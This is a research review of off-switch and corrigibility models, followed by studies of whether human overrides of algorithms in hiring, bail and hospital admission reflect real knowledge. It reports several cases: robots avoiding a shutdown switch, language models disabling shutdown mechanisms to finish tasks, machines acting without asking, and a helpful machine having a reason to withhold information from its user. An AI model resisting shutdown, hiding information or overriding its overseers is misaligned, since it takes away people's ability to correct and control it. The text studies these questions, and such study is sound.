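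These robots take the risky option whatever they learn about θ. They lose 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average. They never earn more than 2 in a game, so their average result is negative whatever the person does.

An off switch changes nothing if the robot decides whether to obey it, because a faulty robot always thinks that carrying on is better. If the switch works regardless of what the robot believes, the person can order the safe option and switch off any robot that takes the other path. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9.

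Even this fails if the robot can take a path that avoids the point where the switch works. Carey considers two ways to remove the incentive to do so. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but then working robots shut down as well and nobody gains anything. The second is to compensate the robot with the reward it expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch lowers the robot's reward by 0.01, but fails if it raises the reward by 0.01.

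Carey also found a gap in the test on early orders. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts the person's orders perfectly during the trial period, because she always seems to order the same thing. Once it acts on its own, it performs the bad action every time. Carey concludes that the off switch should depend on a small module that engineers can check thoroughly, and that the rest of the system should have a slight incentive to keep that module.

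These examples show what can happen, but not how often. They are still a serious problem for the original argument, because people want an off switch mainly for cases where something in the machine is wrong.

### Deference as a fixed value

Designers can also make deference a goal in its own right. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine five separate values in order of priority:

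1. Wait for the person's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that are hard to reverse.
5. Do the task well.

The machine maximizes a weighted sum of the five values, with weights α₁ to α₅ far enough apart that the lower values can't outweigh the higher ones. On the first value, waiting scores 1, while acting or switching itself off scores −1, so a machine that doesn't wait loses 2α₁. The most it could gain from truthfulness, caution and the task together is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, where B is the size of the largest possible task payoff, good or bad. Waiting therefore always scores highest if α₁ is greater than α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

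Nayebi proves that the machine then waits, regardless of what each side has observed or how often the person makes mistakes. The guarantee covers the version of the off-switch game in which both sides see only part of the world. Nayebi also extends it to games with many steps and shows that the chance of a violation stays small if the machine makes slight errors in learning its values or in planning.

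The rule gives up the gains from acting alone. In the earlier example, with p at 0.95 and ε at 0.1, the machine waits even though this loses 0.5 per decision. With a toddler who answers at random, waiting would lose 4.5. Nayebi proves that a machine can satisfy every condition for accepting correction and still do harm on average. To rule this out, the person must switch the machine off whenever her information suggests that stopping is better, and being switched off must not itself be harmful on average. Someone who can't see the puddle may meet the first of these requirements and still send the robot into the water.

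Benavoli and colleagues also propose that an instruction to shut down always take priority over the task, but they note that a written instruction may not be enough. In a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, language models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence over a user's messages.

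Training might work better. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference in training could make it a stable habit. This would help only if the habit carried over to situations unlike those in training.

Other researchers think that machines should sometimes refuse orders. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that machines need to be able to do so, but that operators should be able to reject a refusal, because machines make mistakes too. In Hornig's *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), an assistant may prevent harm that a person doesn't foresee by overriding the person's instruction. This can lead to what Hornig calls a safety trap, in which the assistant keeps preventing harm but the person never reaches the goal.

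## When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, only the person has private information, so a machine that waits for her decision loses nothing as long as she makes no mistakes. But machines often have private information too. The woman in the corridor can see the floor, while the robot may be able to detect that the coffee cup has no lid. If she doesn't know about the lid, she may send the robot over a bumpy stretch that it would have been right to avoid.

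Garber and colleagues study this situation in their partially observable off-switch game, which has four steps:

1. Nature draws a state of the world, S. The person and the machine each receive an observation that depends on S.
2. The machine acts at once, switches itself off, or waits.
3. If it waits, the person either lets it act or switches it off.
4. Both earn u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't.

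Both sides know these rules and the probability of each state, and the person makes no mistakes. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal policy pair, the two rules of behaviour that together give the highest expected payoff.

### Deleting files

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The machine gets a piece of code for the job from another program. Only the machine knows whether this is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

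| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a 1.0 system, while legacy code on a 2.0 system just deletes nothing. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the machine always waits. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she says no. If she has 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she says yes. The code therefore runs only in the bottom row, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

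The pair does better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits for her answer only when it has modern code. She still says no on 1.0 and yes on 2.0, but the legacy code now runs on both systems. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. So a machine that maximizes this payoff will sometimes act without asking the person, even though she never makes mistakes and has the same payoff as the machine.

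Under the better policy, the machine asks only when it has modern code, so she can also infer from the question which code it has. If she has a 1.0 system, she then knows that running the code would lose 5. If the machine always asked, she would know only that running it would lose 1 on average.

Her answers are the same either way, so all of the gain comes from the legacy code that now runs on 1.0. But the message would matter if that combination were worth 6 instead of 3. Someone on 1.0 who thought both kinds of code equally likely would expect to gain 0.5 and say yes, and the modern code would crash her computer. Someone who understood the question would say no. The pair can earn 2.5 if she understands the question, but only 1.25 if she doesn't.

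### When one side's observations add nothing

There are two cases in which it is simple to say who should decide. The machine's observations are redundant if they add nothing about the state to what the person has already observed:

P(S | o_H, o_A) = P(S | o_H),

where o_H is what the person observes and o_A is what the machine observes. The definition for the person's observations is the same with the two sides swapped.

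Garber and colleagues prove that there is an optimal policy pair in which the machine always waits if its own observations are redundant, and one in which the machine never waits if the person's observations are redundant. In each case, the better-informed side can decide alone because the other side has no information that could improve the decision.

The better-informed side doesn't have to know everything. Suppose the person can see both the version and the code, but nobody knows whether the disk is about to fail. The machine can still leave every decision to her, since it knows no more about the disk than she does. If the machine could see the version as well as the code, it would never need to ask, even though it wouldn't know about the disk either. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, where the person is better informed.

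In the file game, neither side's observations are redundant, because the decision depends on whether the code fits the system, and neither the version nor the code type alone reveals that. A display that showed the person only "compatible" or "not compatible" would raise the payoff to 2, the maximum possible, even if the machine saw nothing. She would no longer know the version or the code type, but she would know whether they matched. Garber and colleagues give a similar example, in which replacing two clues with one combined clue raises the payoff from 3/4 to 1.

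### How telling the person more can make the machine wait less

It would be natural to expect a machine to wait more as the person learns more. A second version of the file game shows that this can be wrong. There are now three equally likely systems and two equally likely types of code:

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose at first that she sees only the first digit of the version number, so she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. The machine should then always wait. She says yes on 2.0, where both types work, and no on 1.0 and 1.1, where the average payoff is −3/4. The expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

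Now suppose she sees the full number. The machine does best to run type A without asking and to wait with type B, which she allows on 1.1 and 2.0. This raises the payoff to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, but the machine now waits half as often. If a designer made it keep waiting every time, the payoff would still rise, but only to 7/6.

This is because the players can't freely choose which boxes of the table the code will run in. The machine sees only the column. For each column, it can run the code in every row, run it in none, or leave the decision to her. She sees only the row, so she has to give the same answer in every column that the machine leaves to her.

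In the first file game, the pair would ideally run legacy code only on 1.0 and modern code only on 2.0. They can't do this without messages, because she would have to say yes on 1.0 in one column and no in the other. The best they can do is run the code in every box except the one worth −5.

With three versions, that is again the best set of boxes they can reach, but only if she can tell 1.0 from 1.1. If she sees just the first digit, she has to treat the two alike. If she sees the full number, she can block type B on 1.0 and allow it on 1.1. But if the machine also left type A to her, her "no" on 1.0 would block a case worth +1, so the machine runs type A itself. In other games, the best set that her extra information makes reachable requires the machine to wait more, so whether that information leads to more or less waiting depends on the payoffs.

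For the same reason, a machine with less information may also wait less. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that offers to fix all the bugs in a program but sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant can detect how many bugs there are. Each combination of skill level and bug count is equally likely.

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
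|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can tell all three levels apart should go ahead when there are many bugs and wait otherwise. Novices then say yes and experts say no, so the assistant acts in exactly the right cases, for an expected payoff of 11/6. If it can't tell some bugs from many, it has to treat them alike. Going ahead in both cases contributes 8/6 to the expected payoff and waiting contributes 7/6, so it goes ahead in both and waits only when there are few bugs. The expected payoff falls to 5/3.

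Giving either side more information never lowers the payoff when the person and the machine act optimally together, but it can make the machine defer either more or less often. A designer therefore can't count on making a machine more deferential by showing the person more or the machine less.

### Full and limited communication

The obvious remedy is to let the two sides talk. Garber and colleagues add one round of free messages, which both sides send at the same time, after making their observations and before anyone acts. If either side has enough different messages to report everything it has seen, the other can make every decision. In the file game, the machine only needs to send "legacy" or "modern". The machine can then always wait, and she will run the code only when it is compatible, for a payoff of 2.

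The pair would also earn 2 if she told the machine her version and it decided alone. So when full reports are possible, the payoff is the same whoever decides, and a designer who values deference should have the machine report and the person decide.

Garber and colleagues prove that when reports are partial, an additional message can make the machine defer less. In their example, it goes from always waiting to waiting with arbitrarily low probability. But with their payoffs, a machine that always waits can do equally well by using one of its two messages for two different observations. The game below changes some of their payoffs to break this tie. The machine sees the column, the person sees the row, and all 12 combinations are equally likely.

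| Person sees | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The best policies depend on how many different messages the machine can send:

| Messages available | What the machine does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One, which conveys nothing | Always waits | 2.50 |
| Two | Waits on X and Y, acts on Z | 3.25 |
| Three | Always waits | 3.58 |

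With only one message, she can't tell the columns apart and says yes only in row 4. With two, the machine does best to separate X from Y, where a wrong decision can lose 10. That leaves no message for Z, where mistakes lose little, so the machine acts on Z without asking. If it instead used the same message for Y and Z and always waited, the payoff would be 3.17. With three messages, it can use a different one for each column.

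Limiting what the person can say may also reduce deference. In another of their games, a machine that receives no message from her should wait for her answer after only one of its five possible observations, and the pair earns 1. If she can send one of two messages, the machine should also wait after two more observations, each only when it comes with a particular message, and the pair earns 1.3. Her message narrows down the situation enough for the machine to rely on her answer in cases where it would otherwise have switched itself off.

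### A person who ignores what waiting implies

An optimal policy pair may require a lot of the person. She has to know the machine's policy to interpret its silence or questions correctly, and finding the best pair is computationally hard, since deciding whether a pair can reach a given payoff is NP-complete. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a person who decides from her own observation alone, inferring nothing from the machine's waiting. They cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand usually reason only one or two steps about each other.

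The machine can predict what such a person will do and adjust to it. In both file games and the bug-fixing game, she answers as an optimal player would, so the payoffs and the amount of waiting don't change. The odd effects of information therefore don't depend on her understanding the machine's signals.

But giving her more information can now lower the payoff, as in this game with six equally likely cases:

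| Person's situation | Machine sees A | Machine sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell only whether she is in situation 3, she says yes in the other two, where the average is +1/4. The machine waits on A and switches itself off on B, and the payoff is (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. If she can tell all three situations apart, she says no in situation 2, where the average is −1/2. The machine then does best by waiting every time, and the payoff falls to (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3.

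If she understood the machine's policy, she would know that a question meant A and would say yes in situation 2, so the payoff would stay at 1/2. The extra detail does harm only because she doesn't realize that the question means A. That harm gives a helpful machine a reason to show her less, like the assistants that withhold observations in Emmons and colleagues' games. Explaining the machine's policy to her would remove that reason.

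### If the row were a taste

In the file game, the person's private information is a fact about her computer, but a row could equally stand for a preference, as Harsanyi's types can.

Suppose that both kinds of code work on her computer. One keeps recoverable copies of the files and the other destroys them for good. She either wants to be able to get the files back or wants them gone for privacy, and only she knows which. The payoffs can stay as they were:

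| What she wants | Code that keeps copies | Code that destroys files |
|---|---|---|
| Files she can recover | +3 | −5 |
| Files gone for good | −1 | +5 |

The best policy today is still for the machine to run the code that keeps copies and to ask before it destroys anything, which gives a payoff of 7/4. The machine doesn't need to know whether her answer reflects a fact or a preference.

The difference appears if she deletes files every day. Suppose her row stays the same, and each day the machine gets a new piece of code that is equally likely to be either type. If the row is a system version, the machine learns it on the first day, either from her answer to its question or by running legacy code and seeing whether the files are gone. From the second day on, the pair earns 2 a day.

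If the row is a taste, the machine learns nothing from running the code that keeps copies, because it can see the copies but not whether she minds them. It learns her taste only when it gets the destructive code and has to ask. The chance that it still doesn't know halves every day, and it loses an average of 1/2 in total from not knowing, compared with 1/4 in the other version. It still shouldn't ask about everything on the first day to find out sooner, because that would lose 3/4 that day and save only 1/4 later.

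Once the machine has identified her row, her observations are redundant and it can stop asking. When it can reuse what it learned depends on what the row represented. If the row was her taste, the machine can reuse it when she moves to another computer, but not when a colleague uses hers. If the row was the version on her computer, the machine can reuse it when the colleague uses that computer, but not when she moves to another.

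Suppose the machine interprets her "yes" to modern code on a 2.0 system as a preference for modern code. On a new computer that is equally likely to run either version, it will run modern code without asking and reject legacy code. It will earn 0 on average, while a machine that started again with the original policy would earn 7/4.

### Payoff against deference

Optimal policies earn the most by definition, but Garber and colleagues argue that it still matters when they bypass the person, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. A single number for each outcome can't express every kind of preference, so a machine that avoids shutdown to maximize that number may still do something she would object to. They leave it to designers to decide how much payoff to give up for deference in a particular setting. In the published abstract, they add that maximizing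 the payoff may be short-sighted.

Without messages, a machine that always waits gives up 3/4 in the first file game and, when the person sees the full number, 1/6 in the three-version game. If the machine can report its code, it gives up nothing by always waiting.

Nayebi's machine, which ranks waiting above its task, incurs this loss whenever it can't report what it knows. But Nayebi's version of the game lets the machine send truthful messages. By naming the code in a message, the machine could wait every time in the file game and still get the full 2. A good reporting channel is therefore an attractive first step for a designer who wants deference, provided that it can carry everything relevant and the person understands the messages.

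Garber and colleagues ask how often real situations resemble these games, and the question remains open. They also assume a single round, feedback without a penalty, rules that both sides know, and a person who makes no mistakes. If asking carries a penalty, as in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, the machine in the first file game should still ask about modern code when the penalty is below 2.5. Above that, it should run legacy code and discard modern code without asking.

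Some related models drop these assumptions but also remove the machine's private information. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) allows for penalties on messages and a person who makes mistakes, but only the person has private information. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) allows many steps and penalties for both asking and overseeing, but neither side has private information.

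Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, consider several machines and a person who makes noisy-rational mistakes. In their example, one manager oversees two machines that each control an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them 40/60. Each machine expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 on average and the other to lose 0.48.

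If the other machine were switched off, each would wait for the manager, since waiting is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48. When both are active, each launches without asking, because the manager might otherwise approve only the other campaign. By their own estimates, they then get −0.10 and 0.10, although they would expect 0.39 and 0.40 if both waited. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this problem can't arise if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Their game relaxes the assumption that the person makes no mistakes, but it still has one round and no penalty for waiting. The manager also knows the true payoffs, so the game doesn't extend the case in which each side knows something the other doesn't.

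Tong's 2026 game extends that case. In its main example, a warehouse robot proposes to quickly grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see from the floor. Only the operator knows how much she values speed and how much she minds accidents. Given her preferences, the grab is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the bracket is unsound, so she expects the grab to be worth 49.

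Asking her costs 100. If she doesn't treat the question as a warning, she will let the robot go ahead, so it has no reason to ask and the load probably falls. If she knows that the robot asks only when it has seen a problem, she will stop it. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the robot thinks the probability that she has these preferences is more than 100/840, or about 12%. The threshold doesn't depend on how rare faulty brackets are, because the robot already knows that this one is faulty.

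Tong also examines what happens over many rounds if she is slow to treat the robot's question as a warning. She may learn from accidents, since a faulty bracket causes a visible one in 90% of grabs. Or the robot can keep asking when it sees a fault, even though she ignores the first question, so that she heeds the warning from the next round. Tong proves that this is better than never asking if the probability that she has these preferences is above the 12% threshold divided by the discount factor (the weight on the next round's payoff relative to this one's). The best policy over many rounds remains unknown.

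This game relaxes the assumption of free feedback and, in part, the assumptions of a single round and a person who reasons perfectly. But the robot's private knowledge is still only about facts, and the operator's only about her preferences. When she overrides the robot, it can learn only about her preferences, because she has seen nothing relevant that it hasn't. The robot in the corridor can't assume this, because the woman may have seen a puddle. The private facts and preferences in Tong's game also never change, so the model doesn't cover a bracket that someone repairs or a floor that dries.

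## Checking from records whether overrides carried knowledge

Deferring to people because of what they may know helps only if they have information the machine lacks. Asmar and Kochenderfer's machines could learn how reliable an adviser was, but they were tested only in simulation. Employers, courts and hospitals have let people override algorithms for years, and they keep records of what happened afterwards. Economists and statisticians use those records to check whether the overrides reflected knowledge that the algorithms lacked.

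### Comparing the people chosen with the people passed over

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 jobs to fill at a firm that wants people who stay for at least six months. A test recommends one applicant for each job. Both follow the test 80 times and hire somebody else 20 times. Another branch of the firm then hires everyone they rejected, so the firm can see how long every applicant stays.

| Manager | Own choices who stayed | Passed-over applicants who stayed | Recommended hires who stayed |
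|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| Ben | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 60 of 80 |

The outcome test compares the first two columns. If Ana had always followed the hiring test, 75 of her hires would have stayed, but 79 did. Ben would also have had 75 stay, but only 70 did. They overrode the hiring test equally often, so we can't tell which of them to trust by counting overrides.

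Ana's own choices stayed 75% of the time, compared with 55% for the applicants they replaced. Comparing the first column with the third would be a mistake, because her own choices did not replace her recommended hires, who stayed 80% of the time.

With 20 overrides each, luck could easily produce gaps of this size, so a real test needs many more overrides. The test also doesn't show where Ana's advantage came from. She may have learned something in an interview, or she may just have read the application forms better than the software did. Firms also hardly ever find out what happened to the people they turned away.

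### Hiring against a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hire for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms spent weeks training workers, but half of those who left did so within 99 days. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, though managers could still hire whomever they liked. The data cover 91,000 hires by 445 managers after the test was introduced. Workers stayed about 25% longer once a location had the test, so the ratings contained useful information.

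The study describes a manager's motives with a simple formula. The manager values applicant i at

U_i = (1 − k)a_i + kb_i,

where a is what the applicant is worth to the firm and b is anything else that sways the manager, whether a personal preference or a false impression. The manager gets a private, imperfect signal of a. Managers override the test more often if k is large, but also if their private signal is accurate. Knowledge should lead to better hires, though, and a large k to worse ones. If managers overrode the test only when they knew better, those who did so more often should have had the better results.

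To compare managers fairly, Hoffman and colleagues counted how many times each manager passed over a better-rated applicant for a lower-rated one, and divided by the largest count possible with those applicants. For example, a manager with two jobs to fill, three green applicants and two lower-rated yellow ones might hire one of each colour. That passes over two greens for one yellow, which counts as two. Hiring both yellows would have passed over three greens for each, which counts as six, so the manager's rate is 2/6.

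The average override rate was 22%. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, hires stayed about 6% less time when the manager's override rate was one standard deviation higher. This suggests that many overrides came from bias or error, though some managers may have known things the test missed.

To fill in the missing outcomes, the researchers used applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. Greens in this group stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference too small to be sure of. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. This is close to the comparison in Ana and Ben's table, but applicants who are eventually hired may be better than those who never are, which would make the managers look worse than they were.

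The firms' data also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had declined would seem to have overridden the test. The results held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that all the green applicants had declined.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

Missing outcomes are a worse problem in bail cases, where an American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Someone in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new crime outside, so the records never show whether jailing that person was necessary.

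Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got around this partly by using the fact that chance largely decides which judge hears a case. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 15 of the 90 get into trouble. A strict judge releases 80 of another, similar 100, and 12 of the 80 get into trouble. An algorithm picks the ten of the lenient judge's 90 that it considers riskiest, and seven of those ten are among the 15 who got into trouble. If the court had jailed those ten as well, it would have released 80 people, of whom eight got into trouble. That is fewer than the strict judge's 12, so the algorithm chose better, and we can make this comparison without guessing what anyone in jail would have done.

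In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, following the algorithm's predictions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. But the judges had not seen these predictions, so the study compares the algorithm with judges working alone. It doesn't test what judges add when they override a recommendation.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) tested whether judges' overrides carried knowledge. Their 2023 working paper describes 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. The judges saw risk scores and a recommendation for each defendant. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

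A judge may override the algorithm just because she thinks the city should jail fewer people. To remove the effect of leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared her defendants' rate of misconduct (missing court or a new arrest) with the rate from releasing the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does, but is more lenient, will match it exactly, so any difference in misconduct comes from ranking defendants differently.

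This comparison needs to include low-scoring defendants whom judges jailed. The researchers estimated their behaviour in three steps:

1. They took everyone at or below a given risk score and calculated, for each judge, the share released and the misconduct rate among those released.
2. They fitted a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Because chance assigned the cases, this estimates how the whole group would have behaved if released.
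3. They repeated this for other risk scores, to match the range of judges' release rates.

For all defendants together, the line reached a misconduct rate of 14.7%. The actual rate among the 83% whom judges released was 15.9%. These figures imply a rate of about 9% for the people the judges jailed, so on average they would have committed misconduct much less often than the people released. Releasing everybody would have lowered the rate but raised the total amount of misconduct, because more people would have been free.

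In the published paper, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. In the working paper, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, and an estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released people at random. The 69% estimate is rough, with a standard error of 14 points.

The 90% figure depends on the method for filling in missing outcomes, but changing one choice within that method made little difference. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point, at least 87% still did worse. When they ignored the random assignment and assumed nothing about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

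### How far the judges differed

Among judges with the same release rate, the misconduct rate was 6.6 points higher for a judge at the 90th percentile for misconduct than for one at the 10th. Some of this spread is noise, but the differences persisted. When a judge's results looked one point worse than the algorithm's in early cases, they were about 0.7 points worse in later cases, on average.

Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were very likely to do worse than the algorithm from the rest, whom they call high-skill. Overrides raised misconduct by 3.5 points in the first group and lowered it by 1.5 points in the high-skill group. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. Years of experience and a law degree did not predict a judge's group, although former police officers were less likely to be high-skill. A court that wanted to defer only to the best judges would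 therefore have to look at their results, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rank them reliably.

The researchers then asked whether the high-skill judges had private knowledge or just read the shared data better. They modeled each group's decisions from the information the algorithm also used. If both groups had followed their own models, their misconduct rates would have been nearly the same. In fact, the low-skill judges did worse than their model. The high-skill judges did better than theirs, so they were probably making good use of something the algorithm lacked.

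High-skill and low-skill judges had much the same extra information. They usually decided before the hearing from a written report that included details the algorithm did not use, such as the exact charge and an officer's notes. In a survey, low-skill judges put more weight on race and other demographic details, while high-skill judges put more on mental health, drug use and money. Low-skill judges also released fewer people in the days after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, but high-skill judges did not. Having facts that the algorithm lacks is therefore a poor reason to defer to a person who doesn't know how much weight to give those facts.

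People sometimes do better than algorithms on average. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency that randomized whether analysts got their lists of cases from a manager or an algorithm. Replacing the managers lowered the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Randomizing allows a direct comparison between the two. But the experiment replaced the managers' judgement completely, so it can't show which of their departures from an algorithm's choice would have been worth keeping.

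### Cases that look alike to the algorithm

A person can be less accurate than an algorithm overall and still have information the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the outcome is Y = X + U + noise. The algorithm is given only X. The expert sees both X and U, but considers only whether each is positive or negative, and also makes random errors. The algorithm may be more accurate, yet the expert's prediction contains information about U that no algorithm could extract from X.

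Their audit therefore asks whether a person's judgements predict outcomes among cases that look alike to the algorithm. In symbols, the hypothesis to reject is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that once X is known, the person's judgement Ŷ gives no further information about the outcome Y. The audit has four steps:

1. Pair up cases with the same X, or as nearly the same as possible.
2. Count the person's errors across all the pairs.
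3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two judgements, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. If the real judgements nearly always have fewer errors than the shuffled ones, the person knew something beyond X.

Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and sex. The researchers counted an admission as necessary if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home but returned to hospital within 30 days.

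| Who gets admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Necessary admissions made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choices | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors seem to have known something beyond the nine facts, which a hospital could miss if it looked only at accuracy and replaced them with the score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, there were 44 in which swapping the doctors' decisions would have changed the number of errors. In 42 of these, the doctors admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other home; in the other two, they did the reverse. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, each of the 44 pairs would have been equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a result this lopsided would have been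 below 0.001.

The doctors could ask patients questions and might learn, for example, that a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but don't count towards the score. The audit can't identify what information the doctors used or how much it helped. With so few informative pairs, the audit is better evidence that the doctors had some useful information beyond the score than that they had a lot of it.

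The audit also assumes that a decision doesn't affect the outcome it is supposed to predict. That is doubtful in a hospital, because an admitted patient is easier to treat urgently. At these hospitals a specialist rather than the emergency doctor usually chose the treatment, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Aims that nobody measured

All these methods score people against an outcome, but the person may have been aiming at a different one. Suppose the robot in the corridor recorded whether the floor was wet each time the woman pushed it away. If she pushes it away because she dislikes having it near, most of her pushes will come on dry days. The record will make her look like a bad judge of floors, but the robot would be wrong to ignore her. Similarly, Ben may have hired people who left early but were unusually good with customers.

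Researchers usually respond by measuring the other aims they can think of. Hoffman and colleagues had data on hourly output for about a quarter of the workers. Managers who overrode the test more often did not hire faster workers, so they don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher output. Kleinberg and colleagues considered whether judges might care most about violent crime or racial inequality, and found that their algorithm could reduce both.

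Angelova and colleagues also argue that the law allowed judges in their city to consider only the risk of misconduct. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated harm to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges treated white and non-white defendants more equally than the algorithm did, but the more accurate judges tended to do well on this too. So the low-skill judges were probably not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness.

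Even so, judges respond to things other than risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even where the predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a release that an algorithm supported is easier to defend.

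Elections also seem to affect judges' decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Fear of blame is a bad reason to jail someone, but a better forecast would not remove it, because it isn't a prediction error.

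### Telling a mistake from a preference

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when records can show that a person made a mistake whatever that person's preferences were. In the bail version, a judge dislikes two things: jailing someone who would have come to court, and releasing someone who won't. How much she dislikes each is up to her. If the first costs her c₁ and the second c₂, she should jail a defendant when the chance of missing court is above

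t = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

She may also have private information of any kind and quality. But if her beliefs are accurate, then given what she knows, everyone she releases has a risk of at most t and everyone she jails has a risk of at least t. The same holds for the average risk in any group she releases or jails. So among defendants to whom she applies the same t, no group she released should miss court at a higher rate than any group she jailed would have.

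Suppose that, among people charged with theft, those a judge released despite many missed court dates fail to appear 40% of the time, and those she jailed despite a clean record would have failed to appear at most 25% of the time. No single risk threshold for jailing people can explain both decisions, because it would have to be at least 40% and at most 25%. She could have jailed fewer people and had fewer missed court dates by changing whom she released, however much she cares about either.

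The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that some recorded facts affect the judge's beliefs but not her preferences. In the example, she may be harsher on violence than on theft, but past missed court dates matter to her only as a sign of future ones. If her preferences could depend on every recorded fact, each group could have its own t, and her preferences could explain almost any pattern of decisions. Rambachan suggests justifying this assumption with earlier research or what the law allows, and checking how the results change under different versions of it.

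The second assumption is an upper limit on how many of the people in jail would have missed court if released. Without one, the judge may have had perfect private information and jailed only people who were certain not to turn up. The random assignment of cases provides a limit, because more lenient judges released similar people.

Under these assumptions, at least 20% of judges in New York City made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. They reacted too little to the difference between defendants with clearly low-risk records and those with clearly high-risk records. This is compatible with the 90% that Angelova and colleagues found in another city, because their figure is the share of judges who did worse than an algorithm at an aim set by law, while the 20% is the minimum share whose decisions no permitted preference could explain. A judge in the 20% may also have had useful private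 information about some defendants and misread the records of others.

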